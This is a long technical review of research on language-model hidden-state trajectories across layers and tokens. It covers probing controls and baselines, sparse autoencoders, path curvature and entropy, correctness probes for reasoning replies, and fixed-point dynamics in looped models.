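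The results don't show that displacement is essential, either. When the researchers gave the LSTM hidden states instead of displacements, its average on unfamiliar benchmarks was 4.3 points higher after training on ARC-Challenge, about the same after ARC-Easy, and 7 points lower after OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. A token's displacements add up to its hidden state minus its embedding, so an LSTM that reads them all in order can recover most of what the hidden states contain.

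The order of the displacements seems to help. A network that processed each displacement separately and averaged the results scored 3.6 to 6.1 points lower than the LSTM on unfamiliar benchmarks. But that network also had a different design, so isolating the effect of order would require training the same LSTM on shuffled displacements.

Damirchi and colleagues did not examine generation trajectories, and they leave reasoning that a model writes itself to future work. A future study could record full grids while a model writes its own solutions, then use the same type of classifier to compare a layer path, a row of successive token states and the whole grid.

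## How can a real difference be told from an artefact of the method?

A claim that a property is missing in one place and present in another compares two measurements, so anything that favours one of them can produce the difference. Damirchi and colleagues' comparison of columns with rows, for example, set all the layers against a single one. The following tests each catch a different mistake:

| Test | Mistake it catches |
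|---|---|
| Use the same type of probe and equal training data on both sides | One probe does better only because it is stronger |
| Search every layer and several prompt positions | The prompt's states contained the property, but somewhere else |
| Train a predictor on the text alone | The probe detects something any reader could see |
| Predict the property from position in the reply | The probe only tracks how far the reply has got |
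| Shuffle the recorded states | The result depends on which states occur, not on their order |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | The result comes from the tokens or the architecture, not from anything the model learned |
| Sample several replies to each prompt | The probe ranks prompts by difficulty but can't tell good replies from bad ones |
| Test on new prompts | The probe has memorised the training prompts |

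### Equal probes and a fair search

Suppose a study has 1,000 prompts and one reply of 300 tokens to each. A probe trained on the final state of each prompt gets 1,000 examples, while a probe trained on the state at every reply token gets 300,000. The second may do better just because it has more examples, even though they come from only 1,000 replies and neighbouring states are very similar. It is fairer to take one state per reply, at a fixed token position, and train the same type of probe on both sets.

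A flexible probe can also learn many labellings that have nothing to do with the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones. For example, each word might get a random part of speech and keep it throughout the data. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

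A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task gives better evidence than one that scores 97% and 92%, despite its lower accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Low selectivity can come from the control task rather than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on random parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective method. If each word keeps the same random label, a hidden state that identifies the word also determines the label. This contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states contain no information about the random labels.

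Another problem is that the best of many noisy layer scores is usually too high. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of correctness in diffusion language models, reports the highest AUROC of any layer and acknowledges choosing the layer from those same scores. If 40 layers contained no information about correctness, and their scores varied independently around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best would average about 0.59. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real bias is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and scoring it on another removes the bias. Ashuach and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging scores over layers, though this can hide a property that appears in only a few.

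### What could a reader of the text predict?

A hidden state at a generated token reflects the words the model has already written. A probe that predicts that the model's answer will be wrong may therefore be detecting a mistake already in the text, or even the answer itself. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin first tested probes on logic puzzles by cutting each reply just before the final-answer line. An audit later found that 56% of the replies in one set had stated the correct conclusion before the cut. Kirin then ran new tests on the first 48 tokens of replies that had not yet stated any answer.

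For a given model, the prefix s (the prompt and the reply so far) determines every hidden state, so we can write h = f(s). A probe g on the hidden states therefore has an exact equivalent that uses only the text:

g(h) = g(f(s))

Subhnil and colleagues point out that no probe on hidden states can predict success better than the best possible predictor given the same prefix, s. That predictor outputs E[Y | s], the probability that a reply beginning with s ends correctly.

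A probe can't add information that the prefix lacks, but it can save a reader a lot of work. If the text contains a long multiplication, the model may already have computed the last digit of the product, and a probe can read that digit from the hidden states without doing any arithmetic. The hidden states can also reflect which facts this model has learned, which a reader would have to infer from many examples of its answers.

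A text baseline is therefore only as good as its reader. These are the AUROC scores for predicting correctness from Kirin's 48-token openings:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| the model's probabilities for its own tokens | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.641 |
| linear probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

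Without DeBERTa as a comparison, the hidden states would seem to contain much more information than the text. But DeBERTa's score is also unstable. When Kirin labelled each reply by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. The original comparison includes only 45 incorrect replies, so neither result settles how much a good reader could predict from the text.

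A probe can also predict a label from the format of a text. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise types of reasoning in problems from three datasets. A probe could succeed by recognising the dataset, so they checked whether the same kind of probe predicted the dataset equally well. They repeated the test on the two datasets with four answer options, and again after subtracting the part of each hidden state that was predictable from format. They concluded that the probes detected format rather than the type of reasoning.

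### Position, order and untrained networks

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) transplanted individual hidden states from a model's chain of thought into runs where the model had to answer immediately. Some transplants led the model to the right answer. Linear probes predicted which ones would, with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

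If transplants work more often late in the chain, when the model has nearly worked out the answer, position alone would partly predict whether a transplant works. Two controls can show how much. One gives each position a random label, the same in every reply, so a probe can learn the labels only by tracking position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves any effect of position and removes the rest. For finished replies, a simpler baseline predicts the label from the fraction of the reply completed. During generation the final length is unknown, so a fair baseline has to use the number of tokens so far.

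To test whether order matters, researchers can shuffle the recorded states within each reply. They should train a new classifier on the shuffled states, since one trained on ordered states may fail on shuffled ones only because they differ from its training data.

An untrained network with random weights still has different hidden states for different tokens and positions, so a probe can recover much of the text from them. Because an untrained network writes gibberish, it has to process the trained model's replies for the comparison. If a probe on the untrained network does as well as one on the trained model, the result doesn't depend on anything the model learned. The same test would help explain Anderson's finding that successive velocities tend to point in opposite directions. If this comes from the architecture, an untrained transformer should show it too.

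### Sparse autoencoders and slow changes

Some tools ignore order by design. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, each of which ideally stands for a recognisable concept. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that sparse autoencoders assume these features are independent from one token to the next. The usual training objective is to minimise

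Σ ‖x(t) − D·z(t)‖² + λ·R(z(t)), summed over tokens t

where x(t) is the hidden state, D the dictionary, z(t) the strength of each feature, and R a penalty for using too many features. Every term involves a single token, so shuffling all the tokens in the training data would leave the total unchanged. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior probability proportional to exp(−λ·R(z(t))) at each token. Adding the penalties means multiplying these probabilities, which amounts to assuming independence. It also amounts to assuming that a state late in a text needs about as many features as an early one.

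Hidden states don't fit these assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that their dimensionality grows as a text goes on, and that the previous 500 states account for up to 80% of the variance of the next one. In artificial sequences whose statistics don't depend on position, dimensionality stayed nearly constant.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into two parts:

x(t) = predictable(t) + novel(t)

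An attention layer builds the predictable part from earlier states, and a sparse autoencoder encodes what is left. Only the novel part has to be independent over time. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed hidden states about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders. The researchers also separated the hidden states into slowly and quickly changing components and compared these with the features by centred kernel alignment:

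| Features | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable features were also much more similar within an event than between events.

Some of this follows from how the method works. If the states were random and unrelated, and we averaged the last ten at each step, each average would share nine of its ten terms with the next, so neighbouring averages would have a correlation of 0.9. Tokens from the same event also tend to be close together, so a plain moving average of ordinary features might show events too. Comparing that average with the method's result would show what the attention layer adds.

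Even if a sparse autoencoder's training objective assumes that its features are independent from token to token, the features depend on the hidden states and can still change slowly when those do. But the objective doesn't reward capturing slow changes, so failing to find a property in the features is weak evidence that the property is missing from the reply.

The assumption may also suit some layers better than others. At a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part came to dominate, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders may be well suited to such deep layers. An apparent difference between layers could then come from the tool. Besides reading trajectories, they ran one intervention. They gave the model lists of words in which each word was linked to the next on a small graph, then replaced the final token's representation with that of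 another word. When they used the predictable part of the representation, the model's next-token predictions changed as the graph implies for four of nine words. The intervention didn't work with the novel part or with ordinary sparse autoencoders. They leave larger tests of this kind, during generation, to future work.

### Several replies and new prompts

A probe that only recognises easy prompts can score well across all replies, as the earlier AUROC example showed, and still be useless for choosing between two replies to the same prompt. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this gap in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, using certainty scores computed from next-token probabilities rather than hidden states. For all five reasoning models, all four scores were better at identifying questions a model tends to get right than at identifying its correct replies to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B,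 they identified correct replies to a given question at close to chance level.

Information about difficulty appeared early in the replies, while the weaker information about which replies were correct was concentrated near the end. Two studies of "correctness" could therefore report different timings because one compares questions and the other compares replies.

Kirin compared correct and incorrect replies to the same question. The probe scored the correct reply higher in 74% of 73 pairs from new questions, so it detects more than question difficulty. But a word-frequency classifier reached 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect reply would be first to state an answer, and 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may mainly detect replies that are about to answer too soon.

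Sampling several replies per prompt risks putting replies to the same prompt in both the training and the test data. Subhnil and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap by training a correctness probe twice, once with 97.6% of the test replies sharing a problem with a training reply and once with none. The overlap hardly changed AUROC, which was 0.817 with it and 0.814 without it for their smaller model, but it more than doubled the measured difference in how often the probe missed two types of failure, from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

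Testing on new prompts also matters for interventions. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction from the states whose transplants had given the right answer and those whose transplants had not. They then rotated the state at the end of the prompt to point along it. Llama's accuracy without a chain of thought rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it used a chain of thought. But building the direction requires knowing which transplants gave the right answer. When they used the average direction for each task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The 85% result shows that editing one state can strongly influence an answer, but it doesn't show that the unedited state already contained the answer.

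### Can probes find where a reply went wrong?

Subhnil and colleagues applied several of these controls in an October 2026 study of whether hidden states show why a reply fails and at which step. They sampled 144,000 replies from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The incorrect replies fell into the types described earlier: unrecoverable from the start, unrecoverable after a certain point, or recoverable to the end.

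Before evaluating the probes, they decided that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC beat the best baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05. The main results were:

| Task | Model size | Probe or classifier | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| predict whether the answer is correct (AUROC) | 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | 8B | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| tell hopeless problems from those with a point of no return (AUROC) | 4B | 0.67 | 0.62 |
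| | 8B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| locate the point of no return to within two steps | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

For correctness, the baseline used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work and where the answer appears. The probe beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin, but the margin was smaller than the required 0.05. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved the prediction, so the probe captures information that those features don't. A language model that reads the whole reply would be a stronger baseline.

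The classifier for the type of failure used transcoder activations. It passed the threshold for the larger model (0.055) but just missed it for the smaller one (0.049). The same classifier on ordinary hidden states scored only 0.65 and 0.58, below the baseline without hidden states. Yet the hidden states determine the transcoder activations, so they must contain the information. Anyone who had tested only the hidden states would have wrongly concluded that they lacked it.

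The baseline placed the point of no return a fixed fraction of the way through each reply. This works fairly well because the median point of no return comes 70% of the way through in the smaller model and 75% in the larger. A probe trained to find this point in the smaller model's replies did worse than the baseline in all ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the baseline by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup but gave no clear gain under the other. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained to predict success rates.

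They conclude that their correctness probe can indicate that an answer is wrong, but that no single probe they tested locates the failure better than reply length does. The correctness probe also misses many wrong answers. In the larger model, it rated 81% of the replies that had passed a point of no return as more likely right than wrong.

The location result has two weaknesses. Because of an error in the recorded positions, the state used for the last step came from an earlier step in about half of the replies. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success at some step is 20%, eight independent continuations will all fail 17% of the time, and the step will look unrecoverable. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more, and they don't rule out that a better probe could find the step.

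### A worked design for eventual correctness

Suppose researchers want to know whether it becomes possible only during the reply to decode whether the final answer will be correct. (The numbers here are illustrative.) They choose 2,000 mathematics problems and sample 16 replies to each from one 32-layer model. They train probes on 1,200 problems, choose layers and positions on another 300, and report results on the remaining 500. All replies to a problem go in the same set.

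If 200 of the test problems each have equal numbers of correct and incorrect replies, guessing would give an average within-problem AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52 about 95% of the time, so a score of 0.55 would be hard to attribute to luck.

The researchers record every layer at the last five prompt tokens and at token 200 of each reply, and leave out replies that have already stated an answer. Using the same token in every reply keeps position constant. They then compare these predictors:

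- **Prompt probe:** predicts a problem's success rate from its prompt states.
- **Reply probe:** predicts correctness from the state at token 200. One version trains on a single reply per problem, to match the prompt probe's 1,200 examples.
- **Text reader:** a different language model, fine-tuned on the prompt and the same 200 tokens. A second version gets only the prompt.
- **Other replies:** uses the success rate of eight replies to predict the other eight. This shows how much the prompt determines, even if no probe can find it.
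- **Untrained network:** the reply probe again, on a network with random weights that reads the same replies.

The AUROC scores could follow several patterns:

| Across problems | Within problems | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| prompt probe 0.80, reply probe 0.81 | reply probe 0.50 | Both probes detect how hard the problem is for the model. There is no sign of new information by token 200. |
| prompt probe 0.65, other replies 0.85, reply probe 0.82 | reply probe 0.50 | The prompt largely determines success, but the prompt probe misses this. It becomes easier to decode during the reply. |
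| any | reply probe 0.70, text reader 0.70 | Information about the outcome has arisen during the reply, and the text reader finds it just as well. |
| any | reply probe 0.70, text reader 0.58 | Information has arisen during the reply, and the probe extracts more of it than this reader does. |
| all near 0.50 | all near 0.50 | These predictors found nothing. A better probe or a later token might. |

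If the reply probe beats the text reader, the researchers should try a stronger reader before they conclude that the probe found something in the hidden states that can't be read from the text. The stronger reader still has to be a different model, because a copy of the original would compute the same hidden states. If the untrained network does as well as the trained one, the result depends only on the tokens.

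To compare layers with tokens, researchers can train the same small sequence network separately on a column and a row of 32 states each. The column holds the states from all 32 layers at token 200, and the row holds the states from the best layer at every sixth token from 14 to 200. They then repeat the training with the states in a different random order for each reply. If the row gives better results than the column only when the states are in order, its advantage comes from how the states change along the reply. If the advantage is as large when both are shuffled, it comes from having states at several tokens, and their order adds nothing this network can use.

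## Are the two paths related?

The path across layers and the path across tokens are related in that a single computation produces every state on both. It is less clear whether measurements along one path predict measurements along the other, or whether changing one path changes the other in a specific way. Researchers have found that the path across tokens has a different shape at different depths, and that its shape weakly predicts how uncertain the model is about the next token. Few of their experiments change one path and measure the effect on the other.

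Simple arithmetic already connects the two. Write u(ℓ, t) for the vector that layer ℓ adds at position t, and v(ℓ, t) for the velocity from token t to token t+1 at that layer. Then

v(ℓ, t) = v(ℓ−1, t) + u(ℓ, t+1) − u(ℓ, t)

The difference between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens changes from one layer to the next only when the layer adds different vectors at those positions. If layer 5 adds the same vector of length 100 at every position, every hidden state moves a long way, but the differences between neighbouring tokens are the same as at layer 4.

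Layer paths seem to have a lot in common. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of a GPT-2 model. The paths formed a tight bundle around a common average. These tokens came from separate chunks, but if the paths of neighbouring tokens bundle in the same way, their shared route cancels out of the row's velocities. Much of a layer path's shape would then not appear in the path along the tokens.

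### Paths across tokens straighten with depth

Hosseini and Fedorenko measured the angle between successive steps from token to token in 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 tokens, and averaged it over each sentence at every layer. In the largest GPT-2, the average angle fell by about 8 degrees from its value at the first layer. It hardly changed in the same network with random weights, so the drop comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

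The drop also appeared in trained OPT, Pythia and RWKV models, and was greater in larger GPT-2 models. BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, didn't show the same pattern. These results fit Hosseini and Fedorenko's hypothesis that straighter paths help a model predict the next word, because a straight path is easier to extend.

The path becomes straighter, but it still tends to double back. Unrelated points would give a cosine of −0.5, as mentioned earlier, which corresponds to 120 degrees. The early layers are close to this level, and a fall of 8 degrees from there leaves 112.

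Hosseini and Fedorenko also altered one layer at a time. The path straightened less when they replaced part of the attention computation in an early layer, but it straightened as usual when they disabled the feed-forward part of a layer. So a specific change to a layer can alter the path across tokens. But some dependence on attention is expected, because only attention moves information between positions, and damage to an early layer may disrupt much of what the later layers do. Comparing changes that harm next-token prediction equally would show whether straightening depends on attention in particular.

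Since these experiments use layers only for comparison, a straighter row doesn't imply a straighter layer path.

### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, connected the row's shape to the model's output. They measured uncertainty as entropy:

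H = −Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w), summed over all tokens w in the vocabulary

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit if it splits the probability evenly between two tokens. The model computes these probabilities from the final layer's output, so the study relates a bend in the path across tokens to the result of a path through the layers.

King and colleagues had models read supplied passages and used the average of the three most recent angles before each token to predict entropy. The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, so this measure of curvature explained about 2% of the variance in entropy. The peak was near the layers where the paths were straightest, around layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. In Pythia, the correlation rose sharply about 0.7% of the way through training, when the paths also became much straighter.

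They then changed the bend directly. At layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of Pythia, they shifted the state at one token by a fifth of its distance to the next state and let the remaining layers run. They did this 300 times per token, with five ways of choosing the direction:

| Where the shifts came from | Did a sharper bend go with higher entropy? |
|---|---|
| all directions | no reliable link |
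| a random two-dimensional subspace | no reliable link |
| the main directions of variation in the data | no reliable link |
| the main directions of the text's own steps | yes |
| the plane of the two most recent steps | yes, most strongly |

The result for all directions is weak evidence because, in a space of 1,600 dimensions, almost all of a random shift lies outside the plane where the angle changes. The shift's effect on entropy therefore comes mostly from directions that hardly affect the bend. The controls limited to two dimensions are more informative.

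Even the strongest result doesn't show that the model responds to the angle. An angle depends on three states, and King and colleagues moved only the current one. The plane of recent steps includes the direction from the previous token's state to the current state. Moving the current state along that direction might add or remove content from the previous token, which could change the entropy regardless of the angle. A stricter test would move the earlier states and keep the current one fixed. If entropy still changed with the angle, the relation between the states would matter, not just the position of the current one.

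King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature at layers 7 and 8. Entropy fell slightly on all three test datasets, and next-token prediction didn't get worse. When they rewarded curvature instead, entropy rose on two of the three. They made this comparison only on sentences where training had changed curvature in the intended direction, so the average effect over all sentences may be smaller.

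### When context does not straighten the path

Later work by Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, shows that good predictions don't always come with straighter paths. They placed 36 ordinary words on a six-by-six grid and gave Gemma 2 27B a random walk over it, such as "apple, car, bird", without showing it the grid. They then measured the model's path over a new five-word walk.

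After a long context, the model gave higher scores to words that were neighbours on the grid, and its path over the test words was straighter in the middle layers. Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average straightening and the scores for neighbours correlated at 0.99. But both rise with context length, and any two quantities that rise steadily over five points will correlate strongly, so this is weaker evidence of a link than it appears. Repetition may also explain some of the straightening, since each word has appeared about 28 times on average by the end of the longest walk. A context with the same words in random order would show how much.

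In a more demanding version, each place on a hidden grid could produce any of four words. The path also straightened for word pairs that the model had never seen together but could infer from the grid, so the effect doesn't depend on having seen the exact transition.

The pattern changed when the prompt contained questions with answers, such as countries and their capitals. Adding more examples straightened the path over the line break and "A:" before each answer. It didn't significantly change the path over the answers, even though the researchers used only cases that the model got right. On riddles, eight worked examples made the path over the answer less straight. A row's shape is therefore not a general measure of how well the layers have processed the text. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use different methods for different tasks, but they didn't intervene on the states to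 test this.

Both paths can also change together because of something in the text. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* found that both paths were straighter at the ends of sentences. Whether a word ended a sentence helped explain the geometry of the hidden states, but added much less to explaining how surprising the next token was. The sentence boundary could affect both paths without either path affecting the other.

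### Measuring both directions on one grid

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured both directions while models wrote their own replies. For each layer and token, they computed

change across tokens = ‖h(ℓ, t) − h(ℓ, t−1)‖

change across layers = ‖h(ℓ, t) − h(ℓ−1, t)‖

The joint score, StALT, is a weighted average of the changes across tokens. At each token, a softmax over the changes across layers sets the weights, so layers that add longer vectors get more weight. For example, if two layers add vectors of length 2 and 1, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their changes across tokens are 5 and 3, the score at that token is 0.73 · 5 + 0.27 · 3 ≈ 4.5. The full score is the average of these token scores over the reply.

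The score needs no training on correct and incorrect answers. For five reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect replies was:

| | Across layers only | Across tokens only | Joint score | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
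| SmolLM3-3B | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Across the study's five datasets, the joint score beat the change across tokens in 21 of 25 comparisons, by 0.05 on average. Longer replies are more often wrong, and the joint score beat reply length as a predictor in only 9 of 25 comparisons. All 9 were with Qwen3 models, the family in which Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern. Reply length did better in every comparison with SmolLM3 and gpt-oss. The joint score still had some predictive value among replies of similar length from Qwen3-4B. But each run compares replies to different problems, so the score may partly reflect how hard the problems are.

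The joint score might outperform the change across tokens because it favors a good layer, rather than because the two directions are related. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so a layer that adds a vector of length 50 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that adds a vector of length 40. The joint score could then reduce to the change across tokens at a single layer. If the same layer dominates at almost every token, that layer's row should do just as well alone. Another test would be to shuffle the weights between tokens, which would keep the preferred layers but break any link to particular moments in the reply.

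Furuya and Tanimura also reversed the roles, using the change across tokens to weight the change across layers. On the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.35, 0.21 and 0.23 for the three Qwen3 models. They describe the reversed score as often close to random for these models, but an AUROC of 0.21 is far from random, because flipping the score's sign would raise it to 0.79.

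The same applies to the conclusion that the size of the movement matters more than its direction. On GSM8K, the cosine between neighbouring tokens' states gave an AUROC of 0.16 to 0.19, or 0.81 to 0.84 when its sign is flipped, which is as good as the joint score. On MATH-500, the flipped cosine did worse than the joint score for all three Qwen3 models. So the ranking of these measures depends on the task, and several may detect the same difference between replies.

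The joint score also changed with the model and the prompt. It rose on mathematics problems when Qwen3-4B used its thinking mode, but on difficult science questions it was highest with thinking mode off. When the prompt included more of a worked solution, the score fell among both correct and incorrect replies. Such changes can affect both paths at once, so they don't show whether either path influences the other.

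### Do deeper layers hold information for longer?

A topic usually lasts longer than a phrase, and a phrase lasts longer than a word. If deeper layers represent more abstract information, their states should therefore change more slowly along a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, tested this with the autocorrelation

c(ℓ, τ) = average of φ(ℓ, T−τ) · φ(ℓ, T)

where T is the last token position, τ is a distance in tokens, and φ is the hidden state after centring and scaling. A slow fall in c as τ grows means that states far apart still have something in common.

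They began with artificial sequences of 32 tokens generated from a tree. Fixed rules turn one hidden symbol into two, those two into four, and so on, until the last level gives the tokens. A symbol one level above the tokens governs two of them, a symbol two levels above governs four, and a symbol three levels above governs eight. If each layer of a model works out one more level up the tree, deeper layers will hold information that stays relevant over more tokens.

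A small transformer trained on these sequences largely followed this pattern. At layer 4, the autocorrelation fell in steps where the spans of the hidden symbols ended. These symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured values. The steps also appeared one by one during training as the model learned each level of the tree. Layers 1 and 2 matched the expected levels well, while layers 3 and 4 mixed several levels. This is the clearest evidence that what happens across layers and what happens across tokens have a common cause, because Cagnetta and Acevedo knew the structure the model had to learn.

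Real text has no known tree, so the researchers used features from sparse autoencoders in five language models and counted how many tokens in a row each feature stayed active. The typical run grew longer with depth, though it levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the network, and total autocorrelation also rose. Shuffling the recorded states within each text largely removed the growth in run length, so more frequent activation can't explain that growth.

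The autocorrelation that remained after shuffling was a component common to the whole text. When Cagnetta and Acevedo removed it by subtracting each text's average state, the total autocorrelation levelled off in the second half of the network instead of rising steadily with depth. Part of the apparent "long memory" of deep layers is therefore a constant offset for each text.

Such an offset also can't explain straightening. For centred states of equal length, with correlations ρ₁ between neighbours and ρ₂ between states two tokens apart, the cosine between successive velocities is about

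(2ρ₁ − ρ₂ − 1) / (2 − 2ρ₁)

If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal, the cosine is −0.5 whatever their value, which gives the original 120 degrees. If ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.375, the cosine is −0.375, which gives 112 degrees. A path straightens only if neighbouring states are more alike than states two tokens apart. Features that last for a phrase can therefore straighten a path, but a topic that stays constant throughout the text can't.

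Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed single persistent features from recorded states. This lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and text, while removing a short-lived feature lowered it by less than 1%. The difference almost follows from the definition, because two states that share a component become less similar when one of them loses it. They didn't run the model onwards from the edited states, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these features. The study used only supplied texts, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds when a model generates its own.

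### Models that repeat the same layers

Sarfati and colleagues treat layer number as time, but in an ordinary transformer this is only an analogy, because each layer has its own weights. In a recurrent-depth, or looped, model, depth really is a sequence of repeated steps. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a typical design. A few opening layers turn the input into vectors, a block of layers runs several times with the same weights, and some closing layers produce the output. The loop starts from random noise and receives the opening layers' result on each pass, which keeps its state from drifting away from the input.

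*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats the loop as a dynamical system whose state consists of the hidden states at all positions. For a fixed input, each pass applies the same rule, and the system reaches a fixed point when another pass leaves the state unchanged.

A loop that repeatedly halves a number and adds 1 approaches 2. From 0 it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and from 4 it gives 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. The limit depends on the rule, not on the starting point. If the rule is instead to multiply by −0.5 and add 3, the sequence from 0 is 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on. It also approaches 2, but its values alternate between above 2 and below it.

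Real models show more varied behaviour. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) followed individual tokens through the loops and found that some settled at a fixed point, some circled and others drifted in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. In a mathematics example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that when the state circles from loop to loop, the states after individual layers inside the block circle too.

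*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) compares this movement with position in the text. It counts a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% per loop and stays below 2% for the remaining observed loops. In the recurrent-depth model Huginn, later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between position and the number of loops needed was only 0.14. So a token's position hardly predicts how long its layer path takes to settle, though its content might. Comparing settling time with the bend in the row at the same token would test for a closer relation between the paths.

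The circling may not serve any purpose. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) raises the question of whether it supports the computation or just fades slowly after the useful computation is done, like the swings in the second number sequence. The paper cites earlier work in which looped transformers with the same architecture, training objective and performance settled into different kinds of motion. If that finding holds, the shape of a layer path can vary without affecting the answer.

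### Shared mechanism or coincidence?

Measurements along the two paths can correlate without sharing a mechanism. A feature of the text, such as a sentence boundary, might affect both. The measurements can also use the same data. Furuya and Tanimura's changes across tokens and across layers both use h(ℓ, t), so an unusually long vector at that point can make both large. To avoid this, researchers could scale all states to the same length and take the two measurements from different tokens. They could also compare tokens of the same type, at similar positions and with similar entropy.

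A correlation between the two paths would show only that one predicts the other, not that they share a mechanism. Comparing how well each path predicts some third property, as Damirchi and colleagues do with columns and rows, doesn't show a shared mechanism either. Evidence for one would have to come from an intervention that tests a specific prediction.

Suppose a layer adds a feature that lasts for the length of a phrase. Researchers could remove it and let the model continue running. If the feature helps to straighten the path, the row should become less straight at that layer and above, over that phrase but not elsewhere. Removing an equally large feature that lasts for only one token should not have this effect. If both removals had the same effect, general disruption would better explain the change.

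The reverse test would alter the states at earlier tokens and follow the layer path at a later token. For example, a straighter row might make the model's next-token prediction settle at an earlier layer. King and colleagues measured only the final entropy after changing a state, so their experiment doesn't show how the change developed through the remaining layers.

Recurrent-depth models would allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can shorten a layer path without changing any weights. The researcher could stop the loop early at one token, before its state has settled, and measure the generation trajectory over the tokens that follow. As a control, they could stop the loop at a token whose state had already settled. If only the first change bent the trajectory, and did so in the same way on new texts, the unfinished computation at that token would be the likely cause.
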